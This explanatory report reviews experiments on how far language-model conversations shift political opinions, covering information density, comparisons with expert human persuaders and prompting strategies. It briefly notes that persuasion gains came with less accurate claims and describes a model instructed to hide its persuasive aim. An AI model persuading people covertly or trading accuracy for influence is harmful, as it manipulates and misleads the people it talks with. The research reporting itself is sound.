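# What makes political arguments by language models persuasive, and what persuasion costs in accuracy

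## How the persuasiveness of a language model is measured

Political persuasion by language models is the use of conversational AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, to change what people think about policies, parties and candidates. Campaigns have long sent canvassers to doorsteps for the same purpose, but a language model can talk with thousands of people at once. Researchers have run large experiments to find out how far such conversations move opinions and which features of the arguments move them. Much of the evidence comes from two studies published in December 2025. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*) tested 19 models on British political issues and found that the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*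 (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections.

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns it learned when developers trained it on an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a certain manner, a stage called post-training. A prompt is the text that a model receives before it replies. It includes what the user types and can also include standing instructions from whoever runs the system, which the user usually does not see. In a persuasion experiment, researchers use the standing instructions to tell the model which position to argue for and often how to argue for it.

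### The persuasive effect

Opinion means agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the average opinion of people after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them (the treatment group) and the average opinion of people who had no such conversation (the control group).

Suppose that 1,000 people rate the statement "The government should cap private rents" and their average answer is 50. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk with a model that argues for the cap. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The people who had the conversation now average 61, and the others, the control group, average 52. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups, 61 − 52 = 9 points. The control group's average is subtracted because it rose by 2 points without the conversation, as people answer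 a little differently the second time they see a question. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because, in large groups, it leaves the two halves alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and every other trait.

A Canadian experiment by Lin and colleagues shows why a plain before-and-after comparison misleads. They asked people how likely they were to vote, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. Among supporters of the Liberal leader Mark Carney who first answered 100, the average fell by 1.23 points after the chatbot argued for him. Their answers could not rise above 100, so the fall doesn't show that the chatbot put them off voting. Lin and colleagues give this limit as the likely reason for similar falls in their Polish data.

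In practice researchers also adjust for each person's starting opinion, which removes much of the noise. The calculation fits an equation of roughly this form to everybody's answers:

opinion after = a + b × treated + c × opinion before

Here "treated" is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for the control group, and b is the persuasive effect.

An effect of 9 points could come from everyone moving by 9 points, or from a few people moving a long way while the rest stayed put, so it doesn't mean that 9 people in 100 changed their minds. Researchers have to ask separately whether anyone switched sides. Lin and colleagues did this in their American experiment, where the share of people who said they would vote for Kamala Harris was 3.06 percentage points higher after a conversation with a pro-Harris chatbot than after one with a pro-Trump chatbot.

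### Points and percentages

Findings about persuasion are often reported to the public as relative gains, which sound much bigger than the same findings in points. In one of their best-known results, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an information prompt was 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt. The information prompt told the model to persuade by presenting many facts and much evidence, while the basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. On a 100-point scale, the persuasive effect was 10.60 points with the information prompt and 8.34 with the basic one. The difference of 2.26 points is 27% of 8.34.

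Both figures are correct, but the percentage means little without its base. The weakest model in the study had an effect of only 1.24 points, so a 27% gain would be about a third of a point.

Relative gains are still worth reporting because participants in online experiments are not a cross-section of the public, so the absolute size of an effect may not carry over to other people. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the ranking of methods probably does carry over, since earlier research found that effects among paid online participants correlate strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. If they are right, the claim that the information prompt beats the basic prompt is better supported than the claim that it moves people by 10.60 points.

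### The British experiments on policy issues

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with adults in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The experiments included 42,357 different people, which is very large for research of this kind. The usually cited figure of 76,977 participants counts each person once for every experiment they entered.

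Every participant first passed a short writing test and read a consent form explaining that the study might involve a conversation with an AI model. A computer then assigned each of them one political issue. They rated their agreement with three related statements on the 0–100 scale and explained their view in their own words. People in the treatment group then had a conversation of 2 to 10 turns with a model whose instructions named the position to argue for and one of eight persuasion strategies. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes. Afterwards they rated the same statements again.

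The experiments covered 707 issue stances. The first round of conversations used ten stances taken directly from the polling firm YouGov. For the rest, the researchers combined YouGov's list of topics with stances that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written to their specification, half liberal and half conservative. They then removed unclear and irrelevant stances by hand. With so many issues, a result is unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of one debate.

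The 19 models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced systems of early 2025. Most of the models in this study and the *Nature* study date from 2024 and early 2025. This report discusses experiments on newer models later, where they bear on particular findings.

Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants, depending on the experiment, dropped out after being assigned to a group. This can bias a randomized comparison if, for example, the people who leave are those the model annoyed. The researchers repeated their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results hardly changed. The effect of the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, for instance, fell from about 11.8 points to about 11.5.

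The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive model before any special training for persuasion. GPT-4.5 followed at 10.51 points, Grok-3 at 9.05, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 8.62. Qwen1.5-0.5B scored lowest, at 1.24 points, which was barely distinguishable from zero.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a conversation could be if someone combined the most effective model, prompt, training and personal information about the listener. They used a statistical model to predict how far each combination would shift opinions, selected the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, and measured the actual effect in those conversations. Each prediction came from a statistical model fitted to other conversations, so a conversation's own result could not influence whether it was selected. The persuasive effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for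 the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points, compared with an average of 15.2. The effects are larger in this group partly because people who already agree can move less, since someone who starts at 85 can rise only 15 points on the scale.

### The election experiments

Lin and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates rather than the policies Hackenburg and colleagues had studied. Before the 2024 American presidential election, they recruited 2,306 US citizens, who placed themselves on a scale from 0 (for Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump). Each person then talked with a chatbot that argued for a randomly chosen candidate. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study in *Nature*, the conversation lasted three rounds of messages, and the researchers instructed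 the model to stay respectful and factual and to fit its arguments to the person's stated political preferences. The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada, with Carney against the Conservative Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with the centrist liberal Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki of the right. They also ran an experiment on a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure that would have legalized certain psychedelic drugs.

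The three election experiments had no neutral control group in their main comparison. They compared people who had talked with one candidate's chatbot to people who had talked with the opponent's, so each figure combines the effects of both chatbots. In Massachusetts, the comparison depended on people's initial views. People with mild views talked with a chatbot arguing for either a yes or a no vote, and these two groups were compared with each other, while people with strong views were compared with a control group.

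| Experiment | People | Groups compared | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots | 2.88 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | pro-Poilievre and pro-Carney chatbots | 10.05 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118 | pro-Nawrocki and pro-Trzaskowski chatbots | 9.94 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Massachusetts, mild views | 193 | chatbots arguing for yes and for no | 22.73 (17.0 to 28.5) |
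| Massachusetts, strong opponents | 99 | persuading chatbot and control group | 14.85 (6.0 to 23.7) |
| Massachusetts, strong supporters | 209 | persuading chatbot and control group | −5.57 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The interval after each figure shows its statistical uncertainty, which is large for the small groups in Massachusetts. For Canada and Poland, the number of people includes some whose chatbots were given other instructions, such as to avoid facts, but the difference is only for chatbots with the standard instructions.

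These numbers are not directly comparable with the British ones. If the two chatbots in each country were equally persuasive, each American chatbot accounts for only about 1.4 of the 2.88 points, and each Canadian or Polish chatbot for about 5. These halved figures are the closest equivalent to the 8 to 12 points that the stronger models achieved against a control group in Britain.

The American figure is also far below the Canadian and Polish ones, most likely because opinions of Trump and Harris were already settled. Lin and colleagues' regression, which predicts people's final answers mostly from their answers before the conversation, explains 94% of the variation in the United States, against about 79% in Canada and Poland. By the autumn of 2024, few Americans had much left to learn about Trump. The chatbots had their largest effects on a little-known ballot question about psychedelics,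 where there was far more room for persuasion.

Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which on a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. This comparison somewhat overstates the chatbots' advantage, because people usually see advertisements while doing something else, whereas participants in these experiments had agreed to a political conversation and were paid for it. An outside expert consulted by Science Media Centre Spain made a similar criticism of the British study, adding that the consent form and briefing made it even less like a real campaign. According to AIhub, participants in both studies knew they were talking with an AI. Those in the election experiments also knew it would try to persuade them. This may have made some of them more guarded, which would make the measured effects too small. These data don't show which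 distortion is larger.

### Conversation against a written message

Before language models could converse well, most experiments on machine-written persuasion had participants read a single message. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, for instance, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion after reading either one message of 150 to 250 words, by a human or one of 24 models, or nothing persuasive. To find out what conversation adds, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 and others talk with the same model.

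Reading a message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points toward the message's position relative to the control group, and reading one by GPT-4.5 moved them 6.9. Conversation added another 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues report these advantages as 41% and 52%. The 52% matches the point figures, but the 41% does not, because 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. The advantage in points is therefore the safer figure to use.

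*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, reported two smaller, earlier American studies in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A difference of three points is easy to miss in a small sample, so the British result deserves more weight on whether conversation has any advantage.

It is less clear why conversation persuades more than a static message. A nine-minute exchange lets the model answer a person's own objections, but it also contains much more argument than a 200-word message, and the comparison does not separate these two effects. The advantage also did not last. A month after the first experiment, participants who had talked with GPT-4o differed from the control group by 3.17 points, and those who had only read its message differed by 3.00 points.

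## Information density: the number of factual claims in a conversation

Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. A claim is fact-checkable if someone could check it against evidence, whether or not it is true. Suppose a model arguing for a cap on private rents writes: "Rents here rose by a third in five years, and the average tenant now spends 40% of their income on housing. That is no way to treat people." The first sentence contains two fact-checkable claims, and the second contains none because it expresses a judgment.

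Information density is the total number of factual claims in a conversation, not a ratio as the name suggests, so longer conversations tend to score higher. It still differs from length, because a 300-word personal story may contain no checkable claims. It also doesn't measure whether an argument is good or true. An invented statistic counts as one claim, and so does a correct figure with little bearing on the question. A careful argument about fairness may add nothing to the count.

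Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the claims in their British experiments. They found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, or about 0.7 per message and an average of 5.6 per conversation.

### Claims and opinions across prompts

The researchers calculated the average number of claims and the average final opinion for each of the eight randomly assigned persuasion prompts, separately for four rounds of conversations (two in the first experiment and one in each of the other two). Prompts that produced more claims generally produced larger shifts in opinion, with a correlation of 0.77 and a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. (In the July 2025 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the correlation is 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.) The interval is wide because there were only eight prompts, and it is consistent with almost any positive relationship, from very weak to nearly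 perfect.

On average, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). This estimate comes from the same eight prompts, so it may be less precise than it looks. Comparing the information prompt with the basic prompt in each round also shows a good deal of variation around the average.

| Round of conversations | Claims, basic prompt | Claims, information prompt | Gain in points | Gain per extra claim |
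|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first round | 2.4 | 8.9 | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| First experiment, second round | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.65 | 0.41 |
| Second experiment | 3.4 | 9.1 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| Third experiment | 4.3 | 21.8 | 2.81 | 0.16 |

In the third experiment, the information prompt added about 17 claims, roughly three times as many as in the other experiments, but the gain in persuasion was hardly larger. This looks like diminishing returns, though the comparison is rough because the experiments also used different models and partly different issues.

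More claims did not always make a conversation more persuasive. One prompt told the model to show that other people agreed with the position. In the third experiment, this prompt produced 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic prompt, but was 0.91 points less persuasive. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made more claims per conversation than GPT-4.5 (35 compared with 22) but had a smaller effect (11.8 points compared with 15.5). What the claims are about and how the model uses them must matter too.

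A program that counts claims might also count more of them in a text because of its style, for instance if it sounds technical. To guard against this, Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" instead of the claim count. The correlation with persuasion was higher, at 0.90. This is weaker support than it seems, because people who have just changed their minds may conclude that they must have learned something.

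### How much of the difference between conditions the claims explain

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions in their experiments. A condition is one combination of experiment, model, training method, prompt and use of personal information. Among models that companies such as OpenAI had themselves trained for conversation, the figure was 75%.

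The estimate comes from a two-stage regression. In the first stage, a random forest (a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees) predicts the number of claims in a conversation from its condition alone. The prediction for each conversation comes from trees fitted to other conversations. In the second stage, a linear regression predicts people's final opinions from their starting opinions, the experiment they took part in and the predicted number of claims.

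The analysis uses the predicted number of claims because the actual number depends partly on the participant. Someone who enjoys the conversation stays longer and hears more claims, and may also be easier to persuade. This doesn't affect the predicted number, because a computer assigned people to conditions at random.

The researchers then compared three regressions by their R², the share of variation in final opinions that each one accounts for. The baseline leaves out the predicted claims. The upper bound adds a further prediction, made directly from the condition, of how far opinions will move. The comparison amounts to:

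share explained = (R² with claims − R² of baseline) ÷ (R² of upper bound − R² of baseline)

With made-up values of 0.700 for the baseline, 0.711 with claims and 0.725 for the upper bound, the share would be 0.011 ÷ 0.025 = 44%. So the 44% is a share of only the differences that the choice of model, prompt and training can account for. Most of the variation in people's final opinions comes from what they thought beforehand.

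The figure may be higher for company-trained models because those models are more alike in other ways. The open models in the experiments ranged from very small to very large, and a small model can fail to persuade simply because it writes badly.

### Language models against expert persuaders

If persuasion depends on the volume of information, a language model should have an advantage over any human who has to type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The first three of their four experiments concerned political opinions and covered 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people in total. (The fourth concerned donations to charity.)

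Each participant rated one of ten British policy positions and was then randomly matched with a human persuader or a model, without being told which. The text conversations lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. People in the control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. All the models received the information prompt.

The human persuaders came from four groups. The researchers recruited 132 ordinary people through Prolific, and found 87 more skilled persuaders by running a four-round tournament among 1,154 others and inviting roughly the top tenth. Another 56 were elite debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to use, and each did about eight hours of paid research beforehand. In the third experiment, the persuaders were 19 professional canvassers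 from a British fundraising firm, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. The best performers in every group except the ordinary recruits could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | Models' lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
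| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The figure for the models' lead over the coached debaters uses data from only the second experiment, while the other rows pool all three. In the first experiment, before the same debaters were coached, the models led them by 6.0 points.

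Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. Even the best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, below the models' average of 13.9. The models also led on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points.

The setting favored the models in some respects. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers could work faster. The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with, so the results don't show how a model would compare with a trusted friend.

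### Coaching the debaters and slowing the model

The second experiment tried to close the gap from both sides. On the human side, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk with the model that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their own earlier conversations to see how far each had moved the other person's opinion and what the model would have written at any point.

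After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made about 1.6 more claims per conversation. That is a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to about 4.6. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

For the other side, the researchers held a group of models to human length and speed. In the first experiment, a debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while a model's reply averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. The constrained models waited about 92 seconds before each reply and had a target of 51 words. Because models follow word limits only loosely, the researchers reset the limit every day to bring the overall average back to the target:

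new limit = (target − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

For instance, if the replies had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the conversations, the limit for the rest would have been (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. The actual final average was 55 words.

The constraint cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). The models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). Shorter conversations cannot explain the smaller effect, since people exchanged about as many turns with the constrained models (6.4) as with the unconstrained ones (6.5).

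Participants' ratings of their partners fit the idea that the conversations mainly lost information. On 100-point scales, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by six or seven. Those smaller drops are still sizable, and a less pleasant conversation may also persuade less.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the average number of claims with the persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders from the first two experiments. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as close among the humans alone and among the models alone. After a regression controlled for the number of claims, there was no statistically clear difference between human and AI persuaders. The number of claims also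 predicted persuasion better than the number of words when both were in the same regression.

An R² of 0.89 is very high for research on opinions, but it describes averages, which smooth out nearly all the differences between individual people. The first two experiments also had only four groups of human persuaders, so the close fit among humans is based on very few data points.

### Checking the 0.30 figure

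Results from the slowed-down models can be used to test the earlier estimate. If each claim adds 0.30 points, making 25 fewer claims should reduce persuasion by 25 × 0.30 = 7.5 points. The measured reduction was 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim.

Diminishing returns could explain most of the shortfall. The 0.30 figure comes from prompts that averaged 1 to 22 claims, and the unconstrained models of 2026 went well above that range. Their 0.17 points per claim is close to the 0.16 in the last row of the first table, where the information prompt raised the count to 22. A logarithmic scale accounts for diminishing returns because it treats every doubling as an equal step. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling corresponded to about 2.6 points.

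The later study also differed from the earlier one in using newer models, only ten issues and longer conversations, any of which could matter. Its constraint changed both the length of the replies and the wait before them, so the 4.2 points combine any effects of the two.

The constrained models tied with the coached debaters, although the models made about 12 claims and the debaters about 4.6. Diminishing returns do not explain the tie. At 2.6 points per doubling of claims, the models should still have won by about 3.6 points, which is far outside the measured interval. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters had some other strength that the count misses. The models' advantage therefore seems to come from making more claims, and a skilled human may well be more persuasive than a model that makes the same number.

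### Whether the claims themselves change minds

The researchers assigned prompts, models and reply speeds at random, so we can attribute differences between those groups to the prompts, models and speeds. They did not assign the number of claims, which changed as a result of those choices, along with much else. A model told to present many facts may also sound more expert, write longer messages and order its arguments differently. We can read 0.30 points as the effect of one more claim only if we assume that the prompts changed opinions through the number of claims alone.

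One result from the 2025 experiments suggests that this assumption is too strong. For some of the open models, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model, a second model that picked the candidate reply it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim should have increased persuasion by about 0.35 points. The actual increase was 2.32 points, so the reward model must also have been selecting replies for other qualities.

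An experiment on disclosure shows that the same number of claims can have very different effects. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra the information prompt and had it discuss 60 of the issues from the 2025 study with 1,500 British adults. Using that study's procedure for counting claims, they found that the newer model made 2.0 claims per message, nearly three times the earlier average. The conversations were short, with a median of only 7 claims in total. Among people who received no disclosure, opinions moved by 12.6 points. This figure is not comparable with the effects above, because it is a simple before-and-after change and the issues were chosen for how easily people had been persuaded on them.

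Other participants first read a notice that described the model's aim and its instructions, including one to hide that aim. The model had no information about who had seen the notice. It made slightly more claims to these people, an average of about 8.9 per conversation compared with 8.0, but their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. They were also about twice as likely to voice disagreement in the chat. The effect of a claim evidently depends on how willing the listener is to accept it.

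Adding factual claims probably makes a conversation more persuasive. More claims are associated with more persuasion across prompts and among human persuaders, and the experiment that cut claims most sharply also reduced persuasion. The evidence does not show that each claim adds a fixed amount of persuasion. No study has yet varied the number of claims at random while holding everything else constant.

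### Why more claims might persuade more

Hackenburg and colleagues note that their data fit several explanations. The simplest is that each claim adds a small piece of evidence. If so, the persuasive effect should grow roughly linearly with the number of claims, unless people stop taking in new ones after a while.

Another possibility is that most claims don't persuade a given listener, and a longer list is more likely to include one that does. If each claim has a 5% chance of persuading the listener, the chance that at least one of n claims does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. Tripling the number of claims less than doubles the chance of success, so this explanation predicts diminishing returns without any further assumption.

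People may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes the elaboration likelihood model, a well-known theory that people who care about a question judge the quality of the arguments, while distracted or uninterested people are more easily impressed by how many there are.

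Finally, long, rapid messages may leave people too little time to think of objections. The disclosure experiment fits this idea, since people who objected more were persuaded less. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about objections only after measuring opinions, so they could not show that the objections caused the smaller shift. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that opinions formed with little thought usually fade quickly, and in their follow-up survey the models' effect had not faded faster than the human persuaders' effect.

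Experiments could distinguish these explanations. Researchers could write a fixed pool of claims, measure how persuasive each one is for different people, and then show each participant a random number of them. If the effects add up, the total should follow the sum of the claims' separate effects. If one claim well matched to the participant produces most of the effect, that claim alone should persuade nearly as well as a long list. Adding weak or irrelevant claims would test whether people respond to quantity alone, and the theory predicts that such padding would work best on those who care least about the issue. To test whether speed prevents objections, researchers could show everyone the same long messages and vary only the time between them.

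## Evidence compared with stories, moral appeals and emotion

A model can also argue with few facts. Campaigners have long used personal stories, appeals to values and careful listening, and researchers can instruct a model to do the same. Suppose a model has to win support for a cap on private rents from someone who has written that hard work should be rewarded. It might cite evidence: "Rents here rose by a third in five years, while wages rose by a tenth." Or it might tell a story: "I was chatting online with a nurse who has moved three times in four years. Her daughter has just started at her fourth school."

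Moral reframing means presenting a position as serving values the listener already holds, including values that usually lead people to oppose it. For example, a model might write, "You believe that hard work should pay off. It can't pay off for tenants if every raise goes to the landlord."

These strategies overlap. A story can contain statistics, and a moral argument usually rests on facts about who suffers. Any of them can stir emotion, since the number of evicted children may upset people as much as the nurse's story does. Comparing the instructions given to a model is therefore easier than comparing pure fact with pure feeling.

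### The eight instructions in the British experiments

In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model one of eight prompts at random in each conversation. The table shows how many points higher or lower seven of them scored than the basic prompt, which named no strategy.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Average difference in points | Range over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
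| Information | Lead with facts, studies and data that are new to the listener, and build a logical case | +2.29 | 1.41 to 2.81 |
| Mixed | Switch freely among the six other strategies in this table | +1.37 | 0.86 to 1.87 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument, such as appeals to authority, history and fairness, and rebut objections | +1.26 | 0.72 to 1.97 |
| Social norms | Show that similar people and respected figures agree | +0.04 | −0.91 to 0.54 |
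| Storytelling | Tell a memorable story about one person and connect it to the issue | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.75 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the listener's values and present the position as serving them | −0.78 | −1.82 to −0.25 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions and reflect the answers back, and argue only after understanding the listener's view | −1.53 | −3.47 to −0.68 |

Each average has a margin of error of about 0.45 points either way. Stories and social norms therefore made no detectable difference compared with using no strategy, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse. Even deep canvassing, which came last, still persuaded people, with an effect of nearly 7 points compared with the control group.

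The information prompt did best in the last three of the four rounds. In the first, the debate prompt was slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The best and worst strategies differed by about 3 points in each of the first three rounds and by 6.3 points in the last, which used only advanced models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Those models may follow instructions more thoroughly, in which case a poor strategy would reduce their persuasiveness more.

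The mixed strategy did almost a point worse than the information strategy. This is surprising, because the instructions for the mixed strategy included a full description of the information strategy, so a model could have used that alone. The models evidently did not settle on the strategy that worked best, even though they were free to choose it.

Each instruction changed several things at once. The information prompt also included instructions to use analogies and correct common misconceptions, and the storytelling prompt included an instruction to use facts in the stories. The experiment compared conversations with many facts to conversations with fewer. Moral reframing and deep canvassing produced the fewest claims in every round.

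None of the eight prompts told the model simply to make people angry, afraid or hopeful. The storytelling prompt asked for "emotional details", while the information prompt told the model to avoid emotional appeals. The experiments show that information was more persuasive than stories, moral reframing and listening, as these models carried them out, but they don't settle whether evidence is more persuasive than emotion.

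### A test that included emotion

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested an emotional strategy. British adults talked with a model about one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The second of two experiments, which collected 9,950 responses, compared eight strategies. These included the information prompt from the 2025 study, "emotional activation", and appeals to the listener's identity and to the regret they might feel later.

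The information prompt changed opinions of the petition more than any other prompt, including the emotional one. Effects ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies had no detectable effect. In the first experiment, the information prompt raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn from a pool of 200 randomly generated ones.

The model probably did use the emotional strategy, so the strategy's weaker result probably has another cause. Participants rated how strongly they had experienced the effect each strategy aimed for, and each strategy generally scored highest on its own intended effect.

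This is the most direct evidence on emotion, but the model's task in every conversation was to get a signature, and opinions were a secondary measure. The information prompt did worst at getting signatures. An emotional appeal written to change someone's view of a policy might shift that view more than one written to make them sign.

### Chatbots that could not use facts

In their Canadian and Polish experiments, Lin and colleagues told some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence. If much of a chatbot's persuasiveness comes from facts, these chatbots should be less persuasive.

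One measure was whom people would vote for if the election were held that day. Lin and colleagues report in their supplement that talking with the pro-Poilievre chatbot under its standard instructions raised the share of people choosing him by 7.20 percentage points. Without facts, the rise was 2.46 points, about a third as large. Compared with people who had talked with the pro-Carney chatbot, the effect shrank by 6.90 points when facts were removed, with an interval from 2.85 to 10.96.

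None of the other three chatbots showed a clear loss of effect on vote choice. This is weak evidence that facts were unimportant for them, because the Polish experiment divided 2,118 people among four sets of instructions and two candidates. The pro-Trzaskowski chatbot shifted vote choice by 9.48 points, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.4, so the experiment could have missed a loss of several points. Vote choice also captures only people who switch, so it is less sensitive than a 0–100 scale.

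Another difficulty with this design is that a model that must avoid facts may write vague or awkward replies, which could by itself make the model less persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) raises this objection, and one Polish result fits it. Compared with its rival, the standard pro-Trzaskowski chatbot raised his supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 4.40 points. Removing facts reduced this effect by an estimated 3.55 points, while removing personalization reduced it by an estimated 5.20, so the estimated loss was no larger for facts than for personalization. Both estimates are imprecise, and they concern turnout rather than opinions.

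### An American experiment in which the information prompt did not help

Chen and colleagues also tested the information prompt, using the same wording as the British study. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, included 19,145 Americans and covered a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and lower in-state college tuition for immigrants who are in the country illegally. They measured the effect as the increase in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side, so the figures cannot be compared with shifts on a 0–100 scale.

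Averaged over all the models, the information prompt made no clear difference compared with a plain prompt to persuade. In August it did slightly better on the minimum wage (13.9 points compared with 13.3) and slightly worse on tuition (19.6 compared with 21.0). The results varied widely between models.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
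| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and harms GPT. The evidence for the harm to GPT is stronger. In August, only GPT-4.1's difference exceeded the threshold of about 3 points needed to distinguish it from noise. The gains for Claude and Grok appear in both experiments but are small compared with their uncertainty.

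The drop for GPT is hard to reconcile with the British results, where GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o gained more from the information prompt than an older GPT-4o did, so a general weakness in OpenAI's models can't be the reason. The choice of issues might explain the drop. Americans have argued about immigration and the minimum wage for years, so new facts may be harder to find on those issues than on the 707 British issue stances, many of them obscure. But that would not explain why the same two issues produced gains for Claude.

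The 2.29-point advantage is an average over particular models and issues, so the same instruction may not help every later model.

### What persuasive conversations contain

All the results so far come from experiments that randomly assigned the model's instructions. Researchers have also examined what the models wrote to see which strategies were more common in conversations that changed opinions more. This correlational evidence is weaker because a model adapts to the person it is talking with. If it argues gently with friendly listeners and harder with hostile ones, gentle arguments will look persuasive even if they have no effect.

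Lin and colleagues coded their conversations for 27 strategies. In the American data, politeness, factual arguments and personalized replies were associated with larger shifts in opinion, while negativity and attempts to provoke anger were not. This is weak evidence about how well anger persuades, because the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be respectful and factual.

In the referees' reports, which *Nature* published under the title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee objected that "Simply observing 'the AI used X strategy' is correlational" and asked for an experiment that assigned distinct strategies at random. The version under review covered only the American experiments. The published Canadian and Polish experiments partly meet the request because their no-facts conditions randomize one strategy, but they did not randomize the other 26.

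Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini read samples of conversations and suggest what might explain the differences in persuasion, which gave them a list of ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with persuasion. One extra rating point went with a shift of 0.007 on a five-point opinion scale (interval −0.013 to 0.026). Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone a state representative, had the strongest positive relationship, at 0.379, and rebutting the listener had the most negative, at −0.334.

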